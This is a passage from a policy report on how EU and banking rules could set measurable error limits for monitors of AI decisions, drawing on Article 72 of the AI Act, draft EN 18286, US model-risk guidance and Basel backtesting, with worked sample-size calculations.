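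The legislature also kept the wording in paragraph 4 about providers integrating the monitoring elements into existing plans "using the template". Read literally, this requires a medical device maker that chooses integration to use the template, even though it is voluntary for everyone under recital 41. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles, so it would be useful to settle the point in the guidance.

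### When the duty starts

Article 72 on monitoring and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date, as they do to all other systems. The omnibus replaced a clause in *Article 113*, and the new version defers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, whereas Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Sources conflict on the date, probably because the original clause set 2 August 2027 for the rule that classifies product-linked systems as high-risk "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", which would have included monitoring and incident reporting.

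So the duty formally applies already, but it has almost nothing to apply to. The rules that decide which systems are high-risk (Chapter III, Section 1) and the requirements whose continuous fulfilment the provider has to evaluate (Section 2) are both deferred. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of systems that were on the market before the deferred dates only if the design of those systems changes significantly from then on. Article 72 is therefore best read as taking practical effect on the dates in the table.

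| System | When Article 72 takes practical effect |
|---|---|
| New systems for a purpose in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems in machinery | Not directly: the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems of a type already on the market before the relevant date | After a significant change in design |
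| High-risk systems intended for public authorities and already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Under recital 39, the exemption for older systems covers a whole type and model once a single unit has lawfully reached the market. The provider can then keep selling units without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. This test suits monitoring poorly, because a system can drift without a change in design. A credit-scoring system from 2026 could become steadily less accurate for years without its provider coming under Article 72. Most systems that rely on large AI models will change sooner, since suppliers replace the models often. The guidance should clarify whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

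The timetable is also tight at the other end. The Commission's guidance is due three months before the first providers need a finished plan.

### EN 18286 and the provider's own limits

EU product law usually leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. Once a European standard of this kind is cited in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law it covers. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced that the European standards bodies had published the first one written for the AI Act. EN 18286:2026 covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to make sure its systems comply. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Commission cited the standard in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable on 14 October 2026.

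Existing standards did not adequately cover the post-market monitoring required by Article 72. According to a comparison by the British standards body BSI (2026), the general quality standard ISO 9001 has nothing on such monitoring, and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers evaluation of the organisation's performance rather than of each AI system in use.

The details below come from the public draft of October 2025, CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN 18286* (2025). The final text may differ, so anyone relying on the standard needs to check the published version. They should also check the Commission's decision and the annex linking the standard to the Act to see which articles the presumption of conformity covers.

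Clause 9.4 of the draft extends the monitoring duty from the day a system reaches the market until nobody uses it any more. The provider must identify which systems it monitors and which "quality objectives" the monitoring serves, and plan an effective way to check that those objectives are still met. In planning, it must consider, among other things, possible harm to people, foreseeable misuse, and dependence on deployers and suppliers. It must also gather information from users, logs, regulators and complaints, and act on new risks. If the provider needs the deployer's help to monitor a system, it must put suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where this is necessary to reduce risk. For the claims agent, the instructions could require insurers to re-decide a random sample of refusals each month and send back the results.

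A quality objective, in the draft's definitions, is a measurable goal that the provider sets. The indicators by which it tracks its risk controls can be qualitative or quantitative. Clause 9.4.7 then requires the provider to have a procedure for failures and, "as applicable", to define what counts as a breach of its objectives. The clause names four kinds, for which the software company might write definitions like these:

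| Kind of breach in the draft | A possible definition for the claims agent | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | A refusal for lack of a storm on a day with an official storm warning | Which errors are serious enough to count alone |
| Collection of events over a period | More than 150 uncaught wrong decisions in a quarter | Whether the limit grows with the number of claims |
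| Deviation or shift over time | A miss rate ten percentage points above the March figure | Whether March was a good month to start from |
| Tolerance or threshold range | A miss rate of up to 30%, against a target of 20% | How far beyond its own target it may go |

This checklist is useful because it makes the provider consider sudden failures and slow decline separately. A firm that worked through it honestly would have most of the elements of a statistical duty. But the provider supplies every number, and the draft doesn't require a confidence level. Its wording on tolerances even allows ranges "within which exceeding a threshold is considered acceptable".

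Three providers could have the same month of data, in which a monitor missed 50 of 200 wrong decisions (25%), and differ on whether they met their objectives. A provider whose objective is an observed miss rate of at most 30% has met it. A provider that requires the upper 95% confidence bound on the miss rate to be at most 30% has a breach, because the bound is just over 30%. A provider whose objective is 94% accuracy has met it, because the monitor judged 94.6% of all decisions correctly. Only the second provider, which has the most careful objective, has to open a corrective procedure, look for the cause and document the outcome.

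The draft sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A provider has at most two days where critical infrastructure is involved, ten where somebody has died and 15 in other cases. Before reporting, the provider must establish a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or at least consider one reasonably plausible. No comparable figure governs how much a provider has to find out, so a firm whose monitoring is too weak to connect the harm with its system may never reach the reporting stage.

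### Two other EU models

The omnibus that loosened Article 72 also includes a stricter rule. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent ("nudification") or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably.

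Recital 12 gives examples of what the safeguards "could include": cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering content, checking prompts at runtime, detecting abuse and several others. A provider's measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned output, taking foreseeable misuse and circumvention into account. A provider that observes misuse or receives reports of it must correct its safeguards.

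This is close to a loose performance-based rule. A provider whose image generator readily produces the banned material wouldn't comply, however good its paperwork. The reference to the state of the art also helps with outdated techniques, because a filter that was adequate in 2026 may no longer be adequate once better ones are in common use. But the recital gives no figure for "sufficiently". Suppose that testers make 3,000 varied attempts to obtain banned images and all of them fail. With 95% confidence, the success rate of such attempts is then below about 0.1%. If users make 100,000 similar attempts a month, about 100 could still succeed. A provider and a victims' organisation could disagree about whether this is a sufficient reduction, and the recital gives a court no number for settling the dispute. It does at least require the provider to demonstrate something, so somebody has to run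 the test.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is much closer to Article 72. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Developers who sign it commit to appropriate post-market monitoring to determine whether a model's risks remain acceptable. The code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, providing incident report forms and paying outsiders who find faults. It also provides for independent evaluators to have access to models, but it sets no miss rate for any of this monitoring.

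An open-ended duty is easier to justify for a general-purpose model than for a claims agent. Giving outside evaluators access also adds a check that is not in Article 72. However, the code has limited legal weight. Under recital 41, following a code gives no presumption of conformity, but providers can rely on one to show compliance if it has been officially assessed as adequate.

### What a supervisor could enforce

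Article 72 is a management-based rule. Like the US rules for meat processors, it lets the firm choose both the statistic and the limit. The Article itself sensibly contains no numbers, because it has to cover medical devices, credit scoring and recruitment software, and no single error rate would suit them all. The Act leaves the detail to guidance and standards, but none of the lower layers has set numbers either. The legislature has made the template voluntary, and the draft standard leaves the numbers to the provider.

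A supervisor can still act against a provider that has no plan or ignores the one it has. The software company would clearly be in breach if its plan required a monthly review of 500 refusals but its records showed only two reviews in a year. The supervisor can also check the company's declared accuracy against its data. A challenge to the quality of the plan is less certain to succeed. Since the data must allow the provider to evaluate continuous compliance, a supervisor could argue that a plan to record only alarms and complaints is inadequate, because it can never reveal the errors that nobody noticed. That seems the best legal basis for demanding an estimate of the miss rate, though a provider could answer that other evidence serves the purpose as well.

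A regulator could not penalise the company merely because its monitor misses 25% of wrong decisions, because no EU text sets a limit of 10% or any other figure. It also could not easily make a provider adopt a competitor's stricter objective, unless it could show that the provider's own objective was out of proportion to the risk or left the system short of the Act's requirements.

The supervisor's inspection powers matter more under a rule like this than under a fixed limit. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act for most systems. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for many systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for those embedded in very large online platforms. The omnibus allows the Office to enter business premises, copy data, question staff, order access to an AI system and appoint outside experts. It could have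 experts re-decide a sample of cases and calculate a miss rate that the provider had never measured. It can also fine a firm for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including those missing from the general list of fines, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on firms that fail to carry out certain orders.

The omnibus also allows a numerical limit to become binding on a single firm. A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the AI Office can turn them into legal obligations. If the software company offered to keep its miss rate below 10%, with 95% confidence, and the Office accepted, the company could be fined for a later breach. But this is possible only after the Office has grounds to suspect a breach, and the company has to propose the commitment.

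The present arrangement gives providers an incentive to be vague, because a supervisor can more easily hold them to a precise objective than to a promise to "monitor quality regularly". The Commission could reduce that incentive through the template it must produce by September 2027. For each harmful event, the Commission could ask providers to state the error rate they measure, their limit and confidence level, how many cases they check and how often, and why they consider those figures proportionate. It wouldn't have to choose a single limit. Use of the template is voluntary, though, so a legislature that wanted those answers from every provider would have to require them in a sector-specific law.

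## What bank supervision shows about models and tests

Bank supervisors apply both a management-based rule and a statistical test to banks' models. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the most that a trading desk is likely to lose tomorrow. US supervisors have long described how a bank should manage its models while leaving the choice of methods to the bank. For trading losses, supervisors in many countries also count how often a bank's estimate is too low, and raise its capital requirement if this happens too often. The monitor over the claims agent does a similar job to these models when it gives a refusal a score of 0.83, so a drafter can learn from how banks have behaved under both the rule and the test.

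### SR 11-7 and effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known to bankers as SR 11-7. The guidance divided validation, or checking that a model performs as expected, into three elements. A bank should evaluate the model's design, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with what actually happened, which the guidance called outcomes analysis. The bank should also review every model at least once a year. If outcomes consistently fell outside the bank's "predetermined thresholds of acceptability", it had to consider the model in need of adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment.

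The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on their incentives, competence and influence. An insurer applying the principle to its monitor might appoint statisticians who didn't build the monitor, whose pay doesn't depend on how many claims the agent settles, and who have the authority to take the agent out of service.

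The agencies left the choice of tests to the banks. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's version of the full text for the banks it supervises, tells a bank to choose techniques that fit the model's methodology and complexity, the available data and the size of the risk. Every test has weaknesses, so the bank should use several. It should also document why it chose them and how it interpreted the results.

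According to the same text, a model often needs revision if people frequently override it, meaning they ignore or reverse its output, or if their overrides consistently improve the results. A monitor's override rate can be high simply because errors are rare. In the insurance example, handlers find nothing wrong in 77% of the flagged files. A jump to 90% would be more informative than the 77% rate itself.

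The FDIC also warns that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that works in their favour. Managers at an insurer may investigate quickly when the agent overpays customers but be much less curious when it refuses too many claims. A process duty that relies on complaints from inside the business would therefore be weakest at catching wrongful refusals.

### What SR 26-2 changed

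On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas, including outcomes analysis and effective challenge, but is less demanding.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of review | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model, its purpose and practical constraints |
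| Outcomes persistently outside the bank's thresholds | Changing the model "is warranted" | Changing the model "may be warranted" |
| Who validates | Generally staff who neither built nor use the model | Rigour matters more than the organisational structure |
| Which banks | All banks the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
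| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, including some that run on expert judgement | "Complex" quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |

The new text describes monitoring as an evaluation of whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. A monitoring plan "may" include regular checks of the model's known limitations and procedures for responding to problems. The bank's own policy determines how it responds if a model deteriorates. The bank also sets its own performance thresholds, as it did under the 2011 guidance and as providers do under the draft of EN 18286.

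The larger change is that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from SR 26-2, which sets no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". In a footnote, the agencies keep their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank has no threshold for an important model would therefore have to link that gap to a danger to the bank or a breach of another rule.

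The agencies reasonably point out that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks, and a small bank gains little from an annual review of a spreadsheet. But a rule can leave the choice of methods open and still be binding. Article 72 of the EU AI Act also leaves methods and thresholds to the firm, yet a provider without a monitoring plan breaks the law. A drafter should decide separately how much freedom to give firms and what happens to a firm that does nothing.

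The change is also part of a political dispute. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator was concerned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

### AI agents outside the guidance

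SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers other AI models. The guidance therefore applies to a bank's monitor if it is a conventional statistical classifier. If the bank replaces the classifier with a language model that does the same job, the guidance apparently no longer applies, although the bank's general risk management still does. A rule that defined its scope by the monitor's task would avoid this inconsistency.

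The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, promised a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned, and the agencies appear not to have issued it by early December. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers have had to work out for themselves how to treat AI agents in the meantime.

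In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. It mainly covers systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure and how much authority it has, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may fit their monitoring metrics and thresholds to each use, and may watch for rare, harmful events as well as average performance. Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no enforceable standards.

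State supervisors have produced something similar. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so these questions may affect more institutions than the federal framework does.

Britain and Canada take a broader view of what a model is. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023. It has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models for capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying models, governing them, developing them, validating them independently and limiting the remaining risk. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a system that writes text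 can fall under it. Canada's financial supervisor issued the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. E-23 explicitly includes AI and machine learning and covers insurers as well as banks, so an AI agent that handles claims for a Canadian insurer could fall under it. Both SS1/23 and E-23 are management-based, and neither sets an error rate.

### The Basel backtest, step by step

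Supervisors judge banks' models of trading losses by their results. In the 1990s, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors from the major economies agree on common standards, introduced a statistical test that is still in use. The test, called a backtest, compares a model's past predictions with what then happened. According to the Committee's *Internal models approach*, banks have flexibility in designing the models they use to calculate capital, subject to minimum standards. The test works the same way whatever model a bank chooses.

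1. Each evening the bank estimates its "value at risk", the one-day loss that its portfolio should exceed on only one day in 100. Suppose the estimate is €10 million.
2. The next day the bank calculates its profit or loss. A loss of €12 million is an "exception", because it is larger than the estimate. A loss of €9 million is not.
3. The bank counts the exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, roughly one year. The estimate changes from day to day, so each loss counts against the figure for its own day.
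4. The count puts the bank in a zone: green for up to four exceptions, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more.
5. The zone affects the capital the bank must hold. Under the current Basel standard, one part of the formula multiplies the modelled requirement by 1.5 in the green zone. The multiplier rises to 1.7 at five exceptions and reaches 2 at ten, an increase of a third.

The one-day horizon matters because traders at a large bank change their positions so much in ten days that a ten-day loss would be weak evidence about the portfolio the model had assessed. Even over one day, trading complicates the comparison. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that the estimate generally assumes a fixed portfolio and a sudden change in prices, while the day's actual result also reflects trades made after the estimate. Banks therefore count exceptions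 twice, once using the actual result and once using a hypothetical result that assumes the previous evening's positions did not change. The higher count determines the multiplier.

### Where the zones come from

The zones follow from a short calculation. If the model is right, each day has a 1% chance of an exception, so the bank should expect 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions a year. The actual number will vary by luck. If the days are independent of one another, the number follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly k exceptions is

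C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For no exceptions, this gives 0.99^250, or 8.1%. Adding the results for zero to four exceptions gives 89.2%, which leaves a 10.8% chance that a bank with a correct model will have five or more. The chance of ten or more is about 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* sets out the supervisory framework for these zones. The yellow zone begins at five exceptions, the lowest count for which a correct model would produce that many or fewer at least 95% of the time (95.9% for five). The red zone begins at ten, where the same probability reaches 99.99%.

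The same calculation works for models that are wrong. If a bank's "99%" estimate covers only 98% of days, losses will exceed it twice as often as the bank claims.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Model covers 99% of days, as claimed | Model covers only 98% | Model covers only 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.025% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

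The test is therefore weak. A bank whose model produces twice the permitted rate of exceptions stays in the green zone in 43.9% of years and pays no surcharge. Even at three times the permitted rate, it has about a 78% chance of avoiding the red zone. A supervisor of 20 banks with accurate models should also expect about two of them to land in the yellow zone each year.

A stricter boundary would be of limited help. If yellow began at four exceptions, the model with 98% coverage would still pass in 26% of years, and correct models would fail in 24%. A longer test period works better. If yellow began at 15 exceptions over 1,000 trading days, a correct model would fail about 8% of the time, and the model with 98% coverage would pass only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and by then the bank will probably have changed both its model and its portfolio.

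This explains why supervisors use judgement in the yellow zone. A bank may be able to show that its exceptions came from an unusual market or from trades during the day rather than from a flaw in the model. In the red zone, luck is unlikely to explain the exceptions, so supervisors presume the model is flawed.

The count also does not reflect how far a loss exceeds the estimate, so a loss of €10.1 million against an estimate of €10 million has the same effect as a loss of €200 million. The calculation assumes that exceptions are independent, but a market crisis may produce four in a week. The FDIC text therefore advises banks to check whether exceptions cluster and to compare losses with other points in the predicted distribution as well as the 99% estimate.

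### The profit-and-loss attribution test

Most of the information in a backtest comes from a handful of bad days. The newer attribution test uses all 250 days to check whether a bank's risk model represents its portfolio accurately. Risk models often use simplified prices because the bank has to value its positions under thousands of possible market movements. If the simplification leaves out something important, the model may miss a whole source of loss, and the backtest may show no exception until that source causes losses.

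For each trading desk, the bank calculates two daily results for the same fixed positions. The hypothetical result comes from the full pricing systems the bank uses for its accounts. The "risk-theoretical" result is the profit or loss the risk model calculates from the same day's market movements. The test compares the two series using two statistics.

The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two series agree when each ranks the days from worst to best. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest gap between the two distributions. If the risk model shows a loss of more than €1 million on 20% of days and the full pricing systems show one on 32% of days, the gap at that point is 0.12.

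| Result for the desk | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | Below 0.09 | The desk may use the model without a surcharge |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | The desk may use the model but adds to the bank's capital requirement |
| Red | Below 0.70, or the other statistic is in the red range | Above 0.12, or the other statistic is in the red range | The desk must use the supervisors' standard formula |

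Correlation and the comparison of distributions catch different faults. If a risk model halves every gain and loss, it still ranks all the days correctly, so the correlation is 1, but the distributions differ. A model that produces a realistic spread of gains and losses on the wrong days has a matching distribution but a poor correlation.

Under the Basel Committee's standards, banks must run the attribution test and the backtest every quarter, and a desk must keep passing both to remain eligible for internal models. The desk-level backtest is lenient: a desk loses eligibility only after more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, in a year. A desk whose 99% estimate actually covered only 95% of days would stay within the limit of 12 about half the time.

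Adoption of the attribution test has been slow. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2059* (2022) specifies how to calculate both statistics and the consequences for desks in its yellow, orange and red zones. In June 2025, the Commission postponed until January 2027 the capital requirements that include the test. In the UK, the PRA plans to grant permission for the new approach desk by desk, and in July 2025 it proposed to delay this part of its rules until January 2028. The US agencies requested comment on new capital proposals on 19 March 2026, according to the OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026). One covers banks with significant trading activity, according to the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2026). Until a final rule takes effect, US banks remain under older market-risk rules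 that include the backtest but not the attribution test.

The backtest has a long record, but there is little evidence on how banks behave when their capital depends on the attribution test. A legislature that copied the attribution test's thresholds for AI would be relying on numbers that have hardly been tried.

### How banks responded

*Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) compared daily risk estimates with trading results from the annual reports of the six largest Canadian commercial banks. If the banks' 99% estimates had been accurate, losses would have exceeded them on about 74 of the 7,354 trading days studied, but this happened on only two. Luck cannot plausibly explain the difference. The study calculated that the banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%, and attributed this partly to extreme caution and partly to how banks combined estimates.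 A bank that simply adds the risks of its bond desk and its currency desk ignores the chance that one will gain when the other loses.

All six banks passed the backtest easily, but their estimates were poor guides to actual risk. A supervisor who looked only at the exceptions would have missed this. Because the estimates overstated risk, the banks also held more capital against trading than an accurate model would have required. The study covers one country in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, and it doesn't establish how much of the banks' caution was due to the test.

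Later work found the opposite behaviour in banks under pressure. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared each bank's equity capital with the number of exceptions it had in the following quarter. When a bank's capital fell, its losses later exceeded its own risk estimates substantially more often. The effect was stronger during stress across the financial system and at banks with larger trading operations. Capital ratios may also fall when markets are volatile, and any model does worse in those conditions. To separate this explanation from deliberate underreporting, the study used a discontinuity in the Basel rules that changes how much a bank can gain from underreporting. The pattern around the discontinuity supported the explanation that banks were trying to save capital.

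This result makes it harder to design penalties. The estimates were least reliable when supervisors most needed them, because a bank that is short of capital benefits most from a low estimate of its risk today, while the surcharge for too many exceptions comes later.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) examines credit risk, where the outcome takes much longer to appear. German banks moved to model-based capital requirements in stages, which let the researchers compare loans under the new and old approaches. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If a model predicted a 2% default rate for a group of loans, for example, the actual rate would be 2.5% to 3%. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often than the others, yet carried lower capital requirements.

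Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans that their regulatory models rated as safer, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and priced it in. The lower capital requirements also helped large banks, which could afford to introduce the models, expand their lending at the expense of smaller banks.

The studies suggest that whether firms overstate or understate risk when they supply their own numbers depends on what they gain and how soon an error becomes visible. Trading losses reveal a wrong estimate within a day, but a loan may take years to default, and a bank can attribute a bad year to the economy. The comparison is loose because the studies cover different countries, periods and types of risk. It still matters for AI monitors because many of them are more like credit models than trading models.

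### What carries over to AI monitors

The most useful feature of the Basel backtest is that supervisors define the exception, the period, the confidence level and the consequences, while the bank chooses the model. A bank can replace its model without waiting for a rule change, and the count of exceptions continues. The duty on wrongful refusals could work the same way.

Basel's graduated consequences would also work well for AI monitoring. An insurer with slightly too many misses may have been unlucky, so taking its agent out of service at once would be harsh. A yellow zone could require the insurer to review a larger sample and explain the result, and a red zone could require claims handlers to approve every refusal until the monitor improves. The Basel zones are a good model because their boundaries come from an explicit calculation of how often a compliant firm would land in each zone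 by chance. The calculation should also include the chance that a bad monitor passes, which can be uncomfortably high, as the Basel figures show.

The Canadian study supports a limit on excessive caution. A bank that overstates its risk is at least penalized by having to hold more capital. An insurer whose monitor flags thousands of harmless decisions may use up more of its handlers' time, but it can reduce that burden by letting them spend 20 seconds on each file. A limit on false alarms, or a minimum standard for reviewing flagged files, would make rushed reviews less attractive.

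AI monitors can be easier to test than bank trading models because more data is available. A bank gets only about 250 daily results a year, while the claims agent in the example makes 10,000 decisions a month. An insurer that reviews enough of those decisions at random could estimate its monitor's miss rate more precisely than a supervisor can judge a trading model. The advantage is smaller if errors occur together. A single faulty weather feed could cause 40 wrongful refusals in an afternoon, and treating them as 40 independent events would overstate how much the insurer had learned about its monitor.

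AI monitoring also differs from bank risk modeling because attackers can adapt to the monitor. A fraudster can submit claims until some get past it and then repeat what worked, whereas a bank's market losses don't come from an opponent probing its risk model. Last year's miss rate may therefore be a worse guide to next month than a bank's count of exceptions would be.

The main difficulty in AI monitoring is finding out which decisions were wrong. A bank has a profit or loss for every trading day, so nobody has to decide which days to examine, although accountants may dispute the value of a complicated position. If a monitor misses a wrongful refusal, there is no such record of the error unless someone reviews the file.

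Relying on complaints to find a monitor's misses would greatly understate the miss rate. In the insurance example, suppose that ten of the 50 customers whose wrongful decisions the monitor missed complain and the other 40 do not. The insurer then knows of 160 wrong decisions, 150 that its monitor caught and ten that it missed, and calculates a miss rate of about 6%. The true rate is 25%. Making it harder to complain would lower the reported rate further, even if the monitor stayed the same.

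The problem is worse for harms that reviewers struggle to recognise, such as a hidden software flaw that may surface years later or never. Credit supervision is the closer comparison here, and the German evidence is a warning against letting a firm choose both its own estimates and the evidence for judging them.

An AI monitoring rule therefore has to make firms produce the outcome data that a trading bank gets automatically. For wrongful refusals, the insurer would have to select some unflagged decisions at random and have competent people decide them again, even when nobody has complained. Those people should not know the monitor's score, and their pay should not depend on what they decide.

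## Stating the statistical claim: events, error limits and sample sizes

The number of decisions those reviewers must examine depends on what the insurer claims about its monitor. The duty "The insurer shall monitor refusals effectively" contains nothing they can count, so no sample could show that the insurer had broken it. The duty used so far, a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, is much better, but it leaves open several points that would change the result. A complete claim has seven elements.

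| Element | Wording for the claims agent | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | A refusal that the policy and the facts did not justify | The firm counts only refusals it has already reversed |
| Unit | One refused claim | One firm counts claims and another counts customers |
| Population | Every refusal the agent proposes, in all languages and through all channels | The firm tests only simple claims |
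| True answer | Two handlers decide separately, without seeing the agent's or the monitor's result, and a third settles disagreements | The monitor's supplier marks its own work |
| Error limits | Miss rate of at most 10%, false-alarm rate of at most 5% | The monitor passes by flagging everything |
| Confidence level | The upper 95% bound on each rate must meet the limit | A small, lucky sample passes |
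| Period | Each calendar quarter | The firm reports its best month |

### The event, the unit and the judge

A broad definition of the event can hide a serious weakness. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tested AI models on office tasks in regulated firms. One model scored 92.7% overall but only 31.9% on reconciliation, which means checking whether a financial statement agrees with the records and finding any difference. Similarly, a rule about "errors in claims handling" could hide poor results on refusals.

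The choice of unit and denominator can make the same monitor look good or bad. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) counts an error only if the AI system was wrong and nobody audited the decision, and tries to keep such errors below a target with as few audits as possible. In the invented month described at the beginning, 50 wrong decisions out of 10,000 got past the monitor, so the error rate on this measure is 0.5%, while the miss rate is 25%. Customers may care more about the first figure, but only the second shows whether the monitor works. A firm that can choose will probably quote the first.

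Counting errors this way also assumes that the auditor corrects every error in the decisions they audit. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment that casts doubt on this. Reviewers checked briefs after hearing that the drafter made errors 3% of the time, when the true rate was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews, the reviewer looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When reviewers heard the true rate, they always looked something up and no wrong figure got through. They were able to find the errors, since whenever they looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, they corrected it. An insurer that keeps assuring its handlers that the agent is reliable may therefore get worse answers from them.

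Firms will want AI models to decide the true answer because handlers are expensive. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested four language models on 49 annotated cases about regulatory questions. The models agreed with the annotations 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. These models were small enough to run on a laptop, so larger ones may do much better. A rule could allow an AI judge as long as the firm measures its error rate against human decisions and reports the result.

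### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose the monitor's true miss rate is p. It catches any one harmful case with probability 1 − p, and it catches n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, a run of 299 catches would have a probability of 0.99^299, which is just under 5%. An insurer whose monitor catches 299 out of 299 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. For any limit p, the number of cases needed is

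n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

This gives 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answer, and *Counting the Bandages* recommends roughly that many clean audits before a firm stops reviewing a type of task.

If the monitor misses some cases, the calculation uses the binomial distribution from the Basel backtest. For k misses in n cases, the upper 95% bound is the value of p at which k or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time:

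Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k.

In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate for k misses in n harmful cases. For five misses in 100 cases the bound is about 10.2%, so a monitor that missed 5% of its test cases would narrowly fail a 10% limit. The table shows how many harmful cases the test must contain for a given number of misses.

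| Misses in the test | To support a 10% limit | To support a 5% limit | To support a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

The smallest permitted test, 29 cases with no misses allowed, is a bad choice for a firm with a good monitor. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5%, half the limit, passes it only 23% of the time. The same monitor passes 59% of the time with 103 cases and up to five misses allowed, and about 95% of the time with 300 cases and up to 21 misses allowed. A monitor at the 10% limit still passes the 300-case test less than 5% of the time. In the Article 15 example, 15% of the agent's refusals were wrong, so handlers would have to re-decide roughly 2,000 of a quarter's 2,400 refusals to find 300 wrongful ones.

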